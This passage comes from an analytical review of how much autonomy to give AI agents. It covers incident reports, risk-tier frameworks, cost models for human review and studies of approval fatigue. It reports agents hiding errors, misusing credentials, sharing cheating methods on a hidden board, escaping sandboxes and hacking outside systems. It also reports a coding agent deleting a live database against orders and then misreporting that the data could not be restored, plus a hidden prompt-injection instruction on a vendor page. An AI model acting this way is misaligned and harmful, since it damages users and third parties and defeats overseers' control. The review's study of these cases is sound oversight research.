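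In the review *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) summarises a small 2025 study in which 19 developers used an agent on 33 real software issues. They did better when they worked through an issue with the agent in steps than when they handed over the whole issue at once. Bhati also describes an experiment from early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected to be faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the experiment remains a reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time an agent saves them.

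Human supervision might help most near the start of a task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the original errors. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A person who read the record early might have noticed the error. However, an AI model did the tracing. The study also included only failed runs, so it can't show how often such a person would interrupt an agent that was doing fine.

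### Harms on record

The largest public set of incidents comes from OpenAI. By 16 October 2026, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI published six of these in September, as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) reports that the six involved unreleased models during training and evaluation. The agents hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online, among other things.

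Agents in training and evaluation usually have a lot of autonomy, because developers run far too many for a person to approve each action. Requiring approval would probably have prevented some of these cases, but it would have made the work impractical. Restricting the agents' credentials and internet access would have been more realistic, and would have reduced their agency without changing their autonomy.

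In one set of tests, the agents' freedom lasted for weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how OpenAI models that were supposed to answer cybersecurity questions used a hidden message board to share ways of cheating, and eventually reached the internet. Staff noticed the escape and cleaned up the system, but the agents got out again two days later. OpenAI shut them down only after they had broken into another AI company's network. A modest increase in supervision might have been enough to prevent this. Stopping the tests after the first escape to find out how it happened would have made the later intrusion much less likely.

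An OpenAI agent also broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website, in June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and texts to describe delays and worries in Canberra. The agent was evidently free to attack an outside system without anybody stopping it. A person approving each connection to an unfamiliar site might have refused this one if the request had made the agent's purpose clear. Blocking all such connections would have been more reliable.

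Human approval is also less useful if the agent describes its request inaccurately. Suppose an agent is told to speed up a system and takes this as permission to switch off the safety monitoring that is slowing it down. Requiring a person to approve any change to monitoring would help only if the agent made clear what it was changing. An agent that hides errors, as some did in OpenAI's September reports, might not make this clear. Giving agents no access to the monitoring controls would be safer.

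The best-known case of an agent deleting production data (data that a live service depends on) happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database anyway, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. The agent could run database commands without his approval, so his instruction was the only thing protecting the data. An approval prompt would quite likely have prevented the deletion, since Lemkin was paying attention and had already forbidden changes. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which also protects less attentive users.

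An automated reviewer can block an agent's destructive commands without a person having to approve every step. In a near miss inside Anthropic, Claude tried during a long session to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software). It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs. The reviewer blocked the commands. Anthropic chose this example to promote auto mode, so it is weak evidence of how often the reviewer succeeds.

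These cases are a weaker argument for frequent human approval than they first appear. Lower autonomy would plausibly have prevented the Replit deletion and might have prevented others. But in most of these cases, tighter limits on what the agent could access would have worked at least as well, without depending on anyone to notice a bad request.

### No denominator and few experiments

Calculating a rate for these incidents requires knowing how many times agents ran. Nineteen incidents would be about one in 500 if there were 10,000 runs, but about one in 500,000 if there were 10 million. The total number of runs still wouldn't show whether autonomy affects the risk. If most agents run with little supervision, most incidents will involve agents with little supervision, even if supervision makes no difference. A useful comparison would need the number of runs at each level of autonomy and some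 measure of how risky the tasks were.

The count of incidents is also incomplete. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI said it had chosen not to disclose this because it resembled cases the company had already shared. In early October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more incidents, though none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that there may be much more severe cases that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

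Anthropic has published harm rates for approved and automatically reviewed sessions, but only among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. These rates don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine examples from safety-critical industries and considers mandatory reporting thresholds, voluntary channels and the reporting of near misses. Near-miss reports would be particularly useful with agents, because near misses are probably more common than serious harms and can show which safeguard worked. Companies would have to report them routinely, though, because a few selected near misses, like a few selected incidents, may not be representative.

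The evidence on gains mainly lacks experiments that change only an agent's autonomy. Most productivity studies compare people who use AI tools with people who don't, or one generation of tools with the next, so better models and more autonomy often arrive together. *Human Tool* (2026) shows that a cleaner design is possible. It gave two groups the same model, interface and time limits, and changed only whether the AI could call on a person for help. But its model, GPT-4o, is now several generations old, as is the model in *HAS-Bench*.

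A company that sells coding agents could run a much larger version. It could randomly assign willing customers to approval prompts or an automated reviewer for a month, keep the model the same, and count how many of each group's changes were still in use some months later. This might settle whether auto mode's 25% is real. Serious harms would be harder to study because they are presumably rare. If one session in 10,000 ended in serious harm and closer supervision halved that rate, a trial with 10,000 sessions per group would average one incident in the less supervised group and half an incident in the other, far too few to tell the two apart.

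## Matching autonomy to the task

Published methods for choosing an agent's autonomy start from the task. The developer judges how much harm a mistake could do, how likely a mistake is and what supervision would cost, then turns those judgments into a risk tier, an autonomy level or an expected cost. No experiment can yet determine how much autonomy to allow on a given task.

### What to weigh

Five factors come up repeatedly: the size of the possible harm, whether someone can reverse it, how easily someone can check the work, how reliable the agent is at this task, and what a person's time costs.

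*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines several relevant properties of a task. Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences are if it goes badly. Reversibility is how far the effects can be undone. Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. Software can check a formal mathematical proof, so it matters little whether the agent that wrote it is trustworthy. Open-ended research can't be checked this way, so it calls for either an agent that people have good reason to trust or a lot of skilled human attention.

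That attention can take more time than the work itself. In *HAIF*, a framework for teams that include AI, Bara (2026) points out that an agent can write a 20-page report in seconds, but validating it takes hours. The people who can validate it are often the skilled staff whose time the company hoped to save. For work that a person reviews before delivery, he suggests setting aside 30–60% of the effort for validation, though he hasn't tested this figure in the field.

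Some methods use only two of the inputs. Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide for engineers from the software company PostHog, considers only whether the agent's work is easy to check and whether its mistakes are cheap to undo:

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | The agent works alone | The agent does the work, and a safety check comes before release |
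| **Hard to check** | A person judges the agent's drafts | The agent only assists |

One PostHog engineer had an agent rewrite the company's SQL parser, which interprets database queries. He barely read the new code, because he could check its output automatically. But every query at PostHog goes through the parser, so the company first ran the new version in the background and then switched over in stages. A change to the company's feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a product on and off, was risky and hard to check, so an engineer did the core migration by hand and gave agents the less critical parts.

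The right level of autonomy depends on both the task and the model, since a more reliable model makes mistakes less likely. Yoon goes too far in arguing that it depends on the task and has nothing to do with the model.

Bara's method does take reliability into account. A team rates how well defined the task is, how easy the result is to check, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has done on this type of task. The team then uses a matrix to assign the task one of four autonomy tiers or to rule out using AI. If the work is well defined and easy to check, and the AI has a long record of doing it well, the AI can run almost independently when errors matter little, but a person still reviews everything before delivery when errors could have serious consequences.

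A matrix like this only helps if people follow it. In Bara's own example, a team lets AI assist with a script that changes production data, although errors would be serious and the AI still has a limited record on such work. The matrix has only one row for a record that limited, and following it would have meant not using AI on the script at all.

### Tiers, scores and tables

One way for a developer to combine their judgments of the inputs is to let the worst score set the risk tier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how many people a mistake could affect, whether someone could reverse it and how sensitive the agent's data is. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension, or if its user is only an observer. It can be low-risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension. The framework also averages the scores,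 but the average never changes the tier. An agent that averages 1.5 or more must have scored at least 2 on some dimension, which already rules out the low tier.

This approach keeps minor risks from masking a serious one. For example, a typical decision-support system averages only 1.42, but it is in the high tier because it may handle regulated medical or financial data. But the tiers don't separate agents very well. Of the seven typical agents the paper scores, four are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none are low-risk.

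The scores also depend heavily on who assigns them, as the paper acknowledges. Its typical transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, gets a 1 for action authority, but the rubric reserves that score for agents that can only read or advise. Agents with full authority to execute transactions get a 3, which would have moved this agent from medium to high risk.

The TrustX tier determines which controls an agent needs, not how much autonomy it should have. Low-risk agents need documentation and audit logs, while high-risk ones need measures such as outside validation and perhaps the board's approval. If a developer made the decision-support system ask permission before every action, it would still be high-risk because of its data. So the tiers are more useful for deciding how much scrutiny a project needs before launch than how often an agent should ask permission.

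A formula can give autonomy a larger role. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for financial institutions. They rate an agent's potential impact, I, from 1 to 10 and its autonomy, A, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). They also add up a score, T, for the agent's tools. A tool that only reads internal data counts for 0.5 and one that takes irreversible actions counts for 5, up to a total of 20. The risk score is

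R = 0.6(I × A) + 0.4T

The maximum score is 38. Agents scoring 28.5 or more fall in the top risk tier, and those scoring below 15.2 fall in the bottom one. The cap on tools keeps a harmless agent from looking dangerous merely because it has many tools. One agent in the simulated inventory can read 60 internal sources but do nothing else, and it scores 9.2.

A bank could use the formula in reverse to find how much autonomy an agent can have and stay in a given tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj's trade-execution agent has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13, so it scores 35.2. Lowering its autonomy to 4 gives 29.2, still in the top tier. Lowering it to 3 gives 23.2, in the middle tier, and requiring approval for every trade gives 11.2, in the bottom tier.

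That last result should worry the bank, because an agent that trades with a person's approval would get the same light testing as one that looks up reference data. Agents in the top tier must pass tests against prompt injection, while those in the bottom tier need only checks on the distribution of their outputs. Lighter testing for the trading agent makes sense only if the person approving the trades catches almost every bad one. The paper's definition of maximum impact also includes the absence of human confirmation, so adding approval might lower the impact score too, in which case the formula would count the same safeguard twice.

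Both methods give one grade to a whole agent, although some of its actions may be harmless and others dangerous. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) instead sets autonomy separately for five kinds of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. Its levels run from L0, where a person does all the work, to L4, where the agent acts alone and a person audits it afterwards. At L2 a person approves each action, and at L3 the agent acts alone within set limits. In his summary for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, Zeltser identifies the step from L2 to L3 as the largest, because the agent no longer needs approval for each action.

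The matrix has one row per workflow. This is one of his invented examples, with the row turned on its side:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Monthly clean-up of old firewall rules |
| Autonomy | Read: L4. Write: L3, to turn off rules unused for 90 days. Delete: L2 |
| Accountable person | Network security lead |
| Gate | An engineer approves each permanent removal |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | The agent could turn off a rule that an application needs, so the team keeps disabled rules and can restore them |
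| Review and expiry | An outage is a reason to lower Write to L2, and two clean quarters are a reason to raise Delete to L3. The row expires after six months |

When a row expires, any permission above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it based on the agent's recent record. The workflow continues, but someone has to approve every action, including reads. Zeltser intends this to be annoying, so that the accountable person decides promptly instead of leaving an old permission in place.

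Zeltser chooses the levels by weighing how much damage a wrong action could do against how quickly someone could undo it. He would require a person's approval for any action whose damage would spread faster than anyone could reverse it. If the agent reads untrusted material such as incoming email, he would also require approval for anything costly or hard to reverse, or tighten the limits on what the agent can reach, change or spend.

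He defines reversibility strictly. An action is a deletion unless the agent itself could undo every part of it, in the same system and with the authority it already has. Killing a process is therefore a deletion, because nothing restores what was in its memory. A saved copy can justify giving the agent more autonomy, but the action still counts as a deletion rather than a write, since the copy might be missing when someone needs it.

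Zeltser's method is the most practical of the three for setting autonomy because it produces permissions that a company can build into its software. But he warns that few products can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run. If a company can't enforce a level with either software or a manual check, he recommends choosing a lower one that it can enforce.

### The threshold rule

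None of these methods weighs the cost of a person's time against the losses it would prevent. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) offers a simple rule for doing so. Suppose an agent has reached an answer and can either act on it or hand the decision to a person. Handing it over costs c_l, the price of the person's labour. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it's wrong, where c_w is larger than c_l. Let p be the probability that the agent is right.

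If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)c_w. If it hands the decision over, the cost is c_l. The agent should therefore act only when

(1 − p)c_w ≤ c_l

Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives

p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w

If an error is four times as bad as having to ask a person to decide, the agent should act when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. If an error is 50 times as bad, the agent needs at least a 98% chance. A lower threshold would make the agent act in some cases where the expected loss from acting is greater than the burden of asking, and a higher one would make it ask in some cases where that loss is smaller.

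An agent that applies this rule needs an accurate estimate of p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate increases the expected loss, and that a larger bias increases it more. Suppose the correct threshold is 75% and an agent overestimates its chances by 10 percentage points. It will act when its true chance is only 65%, where the expected loss from acting is 1.4 times the loss from asking. An underconfident agent wastes people's time by asking when it should act. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, the thresholds that models used varied widely.

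A developer can also apply the rule from outside, using an agent's measured accuracy. Suppose an agent issues refunds and is right 97% of the time. If an error costs $200 and a review costs $3, the threshold is 1 − 3/200, or 98.5%. The agent is below the threshold, so a person should review its refunds. Without review, errors cost the company an average of 0.03 × $200 = $6 per refund, compared with $3 per refund for a perfect reviewer.

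### Reviewers who miss errors

Real reviewers aren't perfect, and the rule is easy to extend to allow for this. If a reviewer catches only a share q of the errors, the company pays for the review and also for the errors that get through. The total cost is c_l + (1 − q)(1 − p)c_w. Review is worthwhile only when the losses it prevents are greater than its price:

q(1 − p)c_w > c_l

For the refund agent, this means that 6q must be greater than 3, so the reviewer has to catch more than half of the errors:

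| Policy | Cost of review | Expected loss from errors | Total per refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Reviewer catches every error | $3.00 | $0 | $3.00 |
| Reviewer catches half | $3.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Reviewer catches 13.6% | $3.00 | $5.18 | $8.18 |

The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that people caught in a test by Anthropic. Refunds are quite different from computer commands, and an experienced clerk might do much better. But if the clerk did equally badly, the company would save money by dropping the review.

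Reviewers can also refuse correct refunds. If they refuse 1% of these, and each refusal costs $20 to sort out, the review costs about $0.19 more per refund. Reviewers now have to catch 53% of the errors for the review to break even.

Reviewers can check only the refunds the agent is most likely to get wrong. Suppose 80% of the refunds are routine and the agent gets 99.5% of those right, while the other 20% are unusual and it gets only 87% right. Its overall accuracy is still 97%. If a perfect reviewer checks only the unusual refunds, the total cost falls to $1.40 per refund, less than half the cost of reviewing them all. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors is still slightly better than no reviewer for the unusual refunds, where the break-even point is 11.5%. Finding out which refunds are difficult may therefore save more money than improving the reviewer.

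A company can also reduce the cost of errors by making them easier to reverse. If it held each refund for a day before paying and could cancel most of the bad ones, an average error might cost $50 instead of $200. The expected loss without review would then be $1.50, so even a perfect reviewer wouldn't be worth $3.

A review can be worthwhile and still leave far too much risk. If each error cost $20,000, the expected loss without review would be $600 per refund. A $3 review that caught 13.6% of errors would reduce the total to about $521, including the cost of the review. No sensible company would accept that loss on every refund. It would need a better safeguard, or it would have to stop using the agent for this task.

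### Errors that spread

The calculations so far assume that each error does its damage once. In practice, an agent may build on its own mistakes, as when a wrong inventory figure leads to a series of bad orders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a model that includes this. Let a be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, c_r the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action if errors don't spread. The strength of the spreading is β. The expected cost per action is

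T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first term is the cost of review. The second is the harm from unreviewed actions, which grows faster than the number of those actions because each can build on errors in the others. For example, when β is 1.5 and nobody reviews anything, the average action does 2.5 times as much harm as it would if errors didn't spread.

If β is zero, the answer is all or nothing, as with the threshold rule. The developer should review everything if h is greater than c_r, and nothing if it's smaller. If β is positive, the cheapest policy can be somewhere in between. Setting the derivative of T(a) to zero gives −c_r + h + 2βha = 0, and therefore

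a* = (c_r − h)/(2βh)

This falls between 0 and 1 only if c_r/(1 + 2β) < h < c_r. When β is 1.5, some review is worthwhile once the harm per action exceeds a quarter of the cost of reviewing it, and full review is cheapest once the harm equals the whole cost of reviewing it.

The book gives an optimum of 0.78 for a low-stakes agent whose harm per action is "a third" of the review cost. A third actually gives 0.67. A ratio of 0.3 gives 0.78, so the book's "third" is probably a rounded 0.3. The table below compares both ratios with the book's medium-stakes agent, taking β as 1.5 and the cost of one review as 1:

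| Harm per action (h) | Best share without review (a*) | Cost at the best share | Cost of reviewing everything | Cost of reviewing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Avoiding the wrong extreme matters more than finding the exact optimum. For the first agent, reviewing about a fifth of its actions costs only 3% less than reviewing none. For the medium-stakes agent, the optimum saves less than 1% over reviewing everything, while reviewing nothing doubles the cost. A developer who is unsure about h should therefore lean towards more review, because too much review costs at most c_r per action, while the harm from too little has no such limit.

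The model is only a sketch, and the book acknowledges that nobody has measured h or β for a real agent. The model also treats all actions alike and assumes that reviewers catch everything. Where the law requires a person to decide, the book allows no autonomy, regardless of the trade-offs.

For the total budget, the book takes a result from information security. Under certain assumptions about how spending reduces risk, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss on preventing it. For the refund agent, that limit would be $2.21 per refund. But a perfect $3 review would be worth buying, since it would save the company $6. The 37% limit is a poor guide to whether a particular review is worthwhile, because the assumptions don't hold for a control that removes all of the risk at a fixed price.

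### Where the arithmetic fails

These calculations compare averages, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. A guaranteed loss of $5 and a one-in-ten-million chance of losing $50 million have the same expected cost, but a company might not survive the second. Nobody can estimate such a small probability with any confidence. If the true chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be $50 per refund instead of $5, far more than anything else in the refund example. The crude TrustX rule, under which one high score decides the tier, works better here than an average does, and a hard limit, such as a maximum refund, works better than either.

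The costs may also fall on someone other than the company that sets the agent's autonomy. If the refund agent wrongly turns a customer away, the customer loses the money, and a company that counts only its own losses will set c_w too low. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The rival loses sales, although it had no say in the agent's autonomy. Legal liability could make the agent's owner take such losses into account, but only if records are detailed enough to trace the harm to the agent.

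In the same example, the agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before anyone reviews its work. This is one mistake repeated forty times, and the threshold rule handles such mistakes badly. Suppose the refund agent processes 1,000 refunds a day. If its errors are independent, it makes about 30 a day. But if they all come from misreading a policy, it might get every refund right on 97% of days and every refund wrong on the other 3%. The average loss is the same, but each bad day costs $200,000.

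Repeated errors also make a small amount of review much more valuable. On a bad day, a reviewer who checked 20 refunds and had a 13.6% chance of catching each error would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If that happened early in the day, the company could stop the agent before most of the damage. The 20 reviews would cost only $60, but under the rule for single refunds, none of them would be worth the money. The 95% figure assumes that the checks are independent, which they wouldn't be if the reviewer misread the policy in the same way as the agent and so missed all 20 errors.

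Finally, the developer may not know p, because even a large dataset can contain few examples of some kinds of decisions. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, examined a multinational company's purchasing records, which covered 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. When they distinguished decisions by details such as the type of item and the amount of money, about 12.5% of decisions belonged to combinations that had occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and 1.7% to combinations that had occurred fewer than 50 times. They propose handing a decision to a person if there are too few similar cases, if the usual next step is unclear, or if a lot of money is at stake.

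Pal and Bhattacharya also built a simple simulated agent from the older records and tested it on newer ones. Their estimates of its accuracy were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points, which is quite good. But the refund agent is only 1.5 points below its threshold, so an error of that size could easily reverse the decision whether to review its work.

Gathering enough evidence is hardest when errors are expensive. To be 95% confident that the refund agent meets its 98.5% threshold, the company would need to see about 200 refunds in a row without an error. If an error cost $20,000, the threshold would rise to 99.985%, and the company would need about 20,000 in a row. It might have to start the count again whenever it changed the model. For such a task, limiting the size of refunds or delaying payment would probably help more than estimating p more precisely.

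## Human approval of single actions

Review is worth the effort only if the reviewer catches enough errors, and people who approve an agent's actions one at a time may catch very few. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which deny rules block some actions, allow rules let low-risk ones run, and a person decides on the rest. For each remaining action, an approval prompt appears, and the agent waits while the user looks at the action and clicks to allow or refuse it.

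Asking users to approve each action protects them only if they read the request, understand what the action would do and are willing to refuse. Users busy with other work may not read the request, and even experts can find it hard to tell what an action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

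Refusing an action also delays the user's task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It adds that agents tend to look for another way to reach the same goal after a refusal. This helps if the user objected only to the method, but a user who objected to the goal may have to refuse several attempts at it.

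### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether people refuse dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

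The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
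|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, people were a poor backup for the software reviewer. Adding these testers' judgment to the reviewer's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed (5.2%), a lower rate than their overall 13.6%.

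With this many testers, chance alone could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The study's design is a bigger concern. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose by clicking "approve", so people protecting a real database might do better. But every tester saw a blatantly dangerous command in a single session. Such commands are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, and often less obvious, so people might do worse.

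The decline over a session is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If the vendor didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest throughout.

The experiment also leaves out false blocks, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no figures for how many safe commands the testers or the reviewer stopped in these sessions, though it has measured the reviewer's false blocks separately, on other data. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to justify its new default.

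Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools on his blog, responded the next day. He accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, mainly those about prompt injection.

### Higher catch rates elsewhere

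No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment, but two smaller studies found that people refused far more often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

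In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 20 volunteers a conventional prompt that briefly described each action. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set, and the volunteers refused 45% of those.

People may have stayed more alert in the two studies where bad requests were common. Bad requests made up half of the prompts in one and more than a third in the other, compared with one per session in Anthropic's study. The results could also reflect differences in the studies' participants, tasks and wording. Yan's prompts, for example, described each action in plain language.

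Results from another group in Yan's study also count against this explanation. A model had already cleared eight harmless actions for these 44 people, so seven of the ten prompts they saw were for actions nobody had requested. They blocked 53.9% of these, no better than people who saw all 18 prompts. So 13.6% is not a universal rate, but even in the best of these results, people let two in five unrequested actions through.

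### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that anyone was careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people review plans more carefully. That is plausible, but users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, a reason that rarely applies to a single command such as one that lists files.

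The spread of blanket permissions is better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules such as one allowing any Python program. Such rules are nearly as broad as allowing every command, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

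*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 reports of agents harming people's files, 105 of which involved a problem with user review. In 80 of these 105, the user had auto-approved the action, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a nickname for auto-approving everything. Some users had accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so the figures don't measure how often approval fails.

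People who still see the prompts don't always read them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

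Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve. The sample wasn't representative and people were describing their own habits, but the survey gives little reason to think that warning developers about the risks will make them read approval prompts.

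Anthropic has also compared real sessions under manual approval and under the automated reviewer. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer.

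This comparison is much weaker than the experiment, because differences in which sessions were flagged could produce the gap. Suppose manual approval and the automated reviewer were each used in 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in ten of each. If the safety systems flagged those ten and 149 harmless sessions under manual approval, the harm rate among flagged sessions would be 6.3%. If they flagged all ten harmful sessions and 407 harmless ones under the automated reviewer, perhaps because those sessions ran longer, the rate would be 2.4%, even though both methods were equally safe.

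Users also chose their own mode, and careful ones may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Because blanket permissions are so common, some of the harmful commands in the manual sessions may have run without an approval prompt. The figures show that serious harm occurs in sessions with manual approval, but they can't establish that the automated reviewer reduces it.

### Supervising an agent on websites

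People also miss things when they supervise agents on ordinary web pages. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate a site's visitors, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. They built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two participants did half the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, on the other half. When supervising, they watched a recording of the agent and could pause it, let it continue or skip the task.

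Participants generally did better as supervisors. The share who avoided the dark pattern rose on ten sites, stayed at 100% on four and fell on two. With the pre-ticked box, the share rose from 33% to 80%. Many avoided the dark pattern without noticing it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions.

Some of the improvement may be due to the agent. On every site in an earlier phase, Operator had either avoided the dark pattern or stopped to ask the user. On the five sites where it had stopped to ask, the share of supervisors who avoided the dark pattern ranged from 25% to 82%. Each rate comes from only about 11 people, but the rates suggest that people can still make the wrong choice even when an agent stops at the right moment.

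Supervision also narrowed what people looked at, an effect the researchers call attentional tunnelling. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the screen showed its actions but not its reasons. Tang and colleagues warn that confirmations without such information become "blind approvals".

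The agent in this study was working normally. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested people using agents that an attacker had compromised, and very few noticed that the agent was deceiving them.

### Fewer prompts

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for approval.

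*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates how frequent requests weaken review by describing a person who approves 300 routine actions and then a malicious one. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands late in a long session. If a filter had removed most of the routine prompts by then, they might still have caught 17% of the dangerous commands they saw. The filter would be an improvement as long as it sent them at least three in ten of the dangerous commands. This assumes that the earlier prompts caused the testers' catch rate to decline and that actions the filter doesn't send for review run unchecked.

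Yan's results are less encouraging. Automatically approving eight harmless actions didn't lead people to block more of the bad ones. Another 35 participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but these participants blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked about every action.

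Most of the rules postponed the decision, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that came back to them as prompts. Yan can't explain why they approved so many, and a day with 18 actions is too short to test whether fewer prompts prevent fatigue over hundreds of actions. But the study does show that "ask me first" is a weak limit if the person usually agrees.

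Timing checks well can save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that balances the time a check takes against the time lost if an early error forces the agent to redo later steps. In a test with 48 participants, checks at the points the model selected reduced task time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study measured time and preference, but not whether better timing helps people catch dangerous actions.

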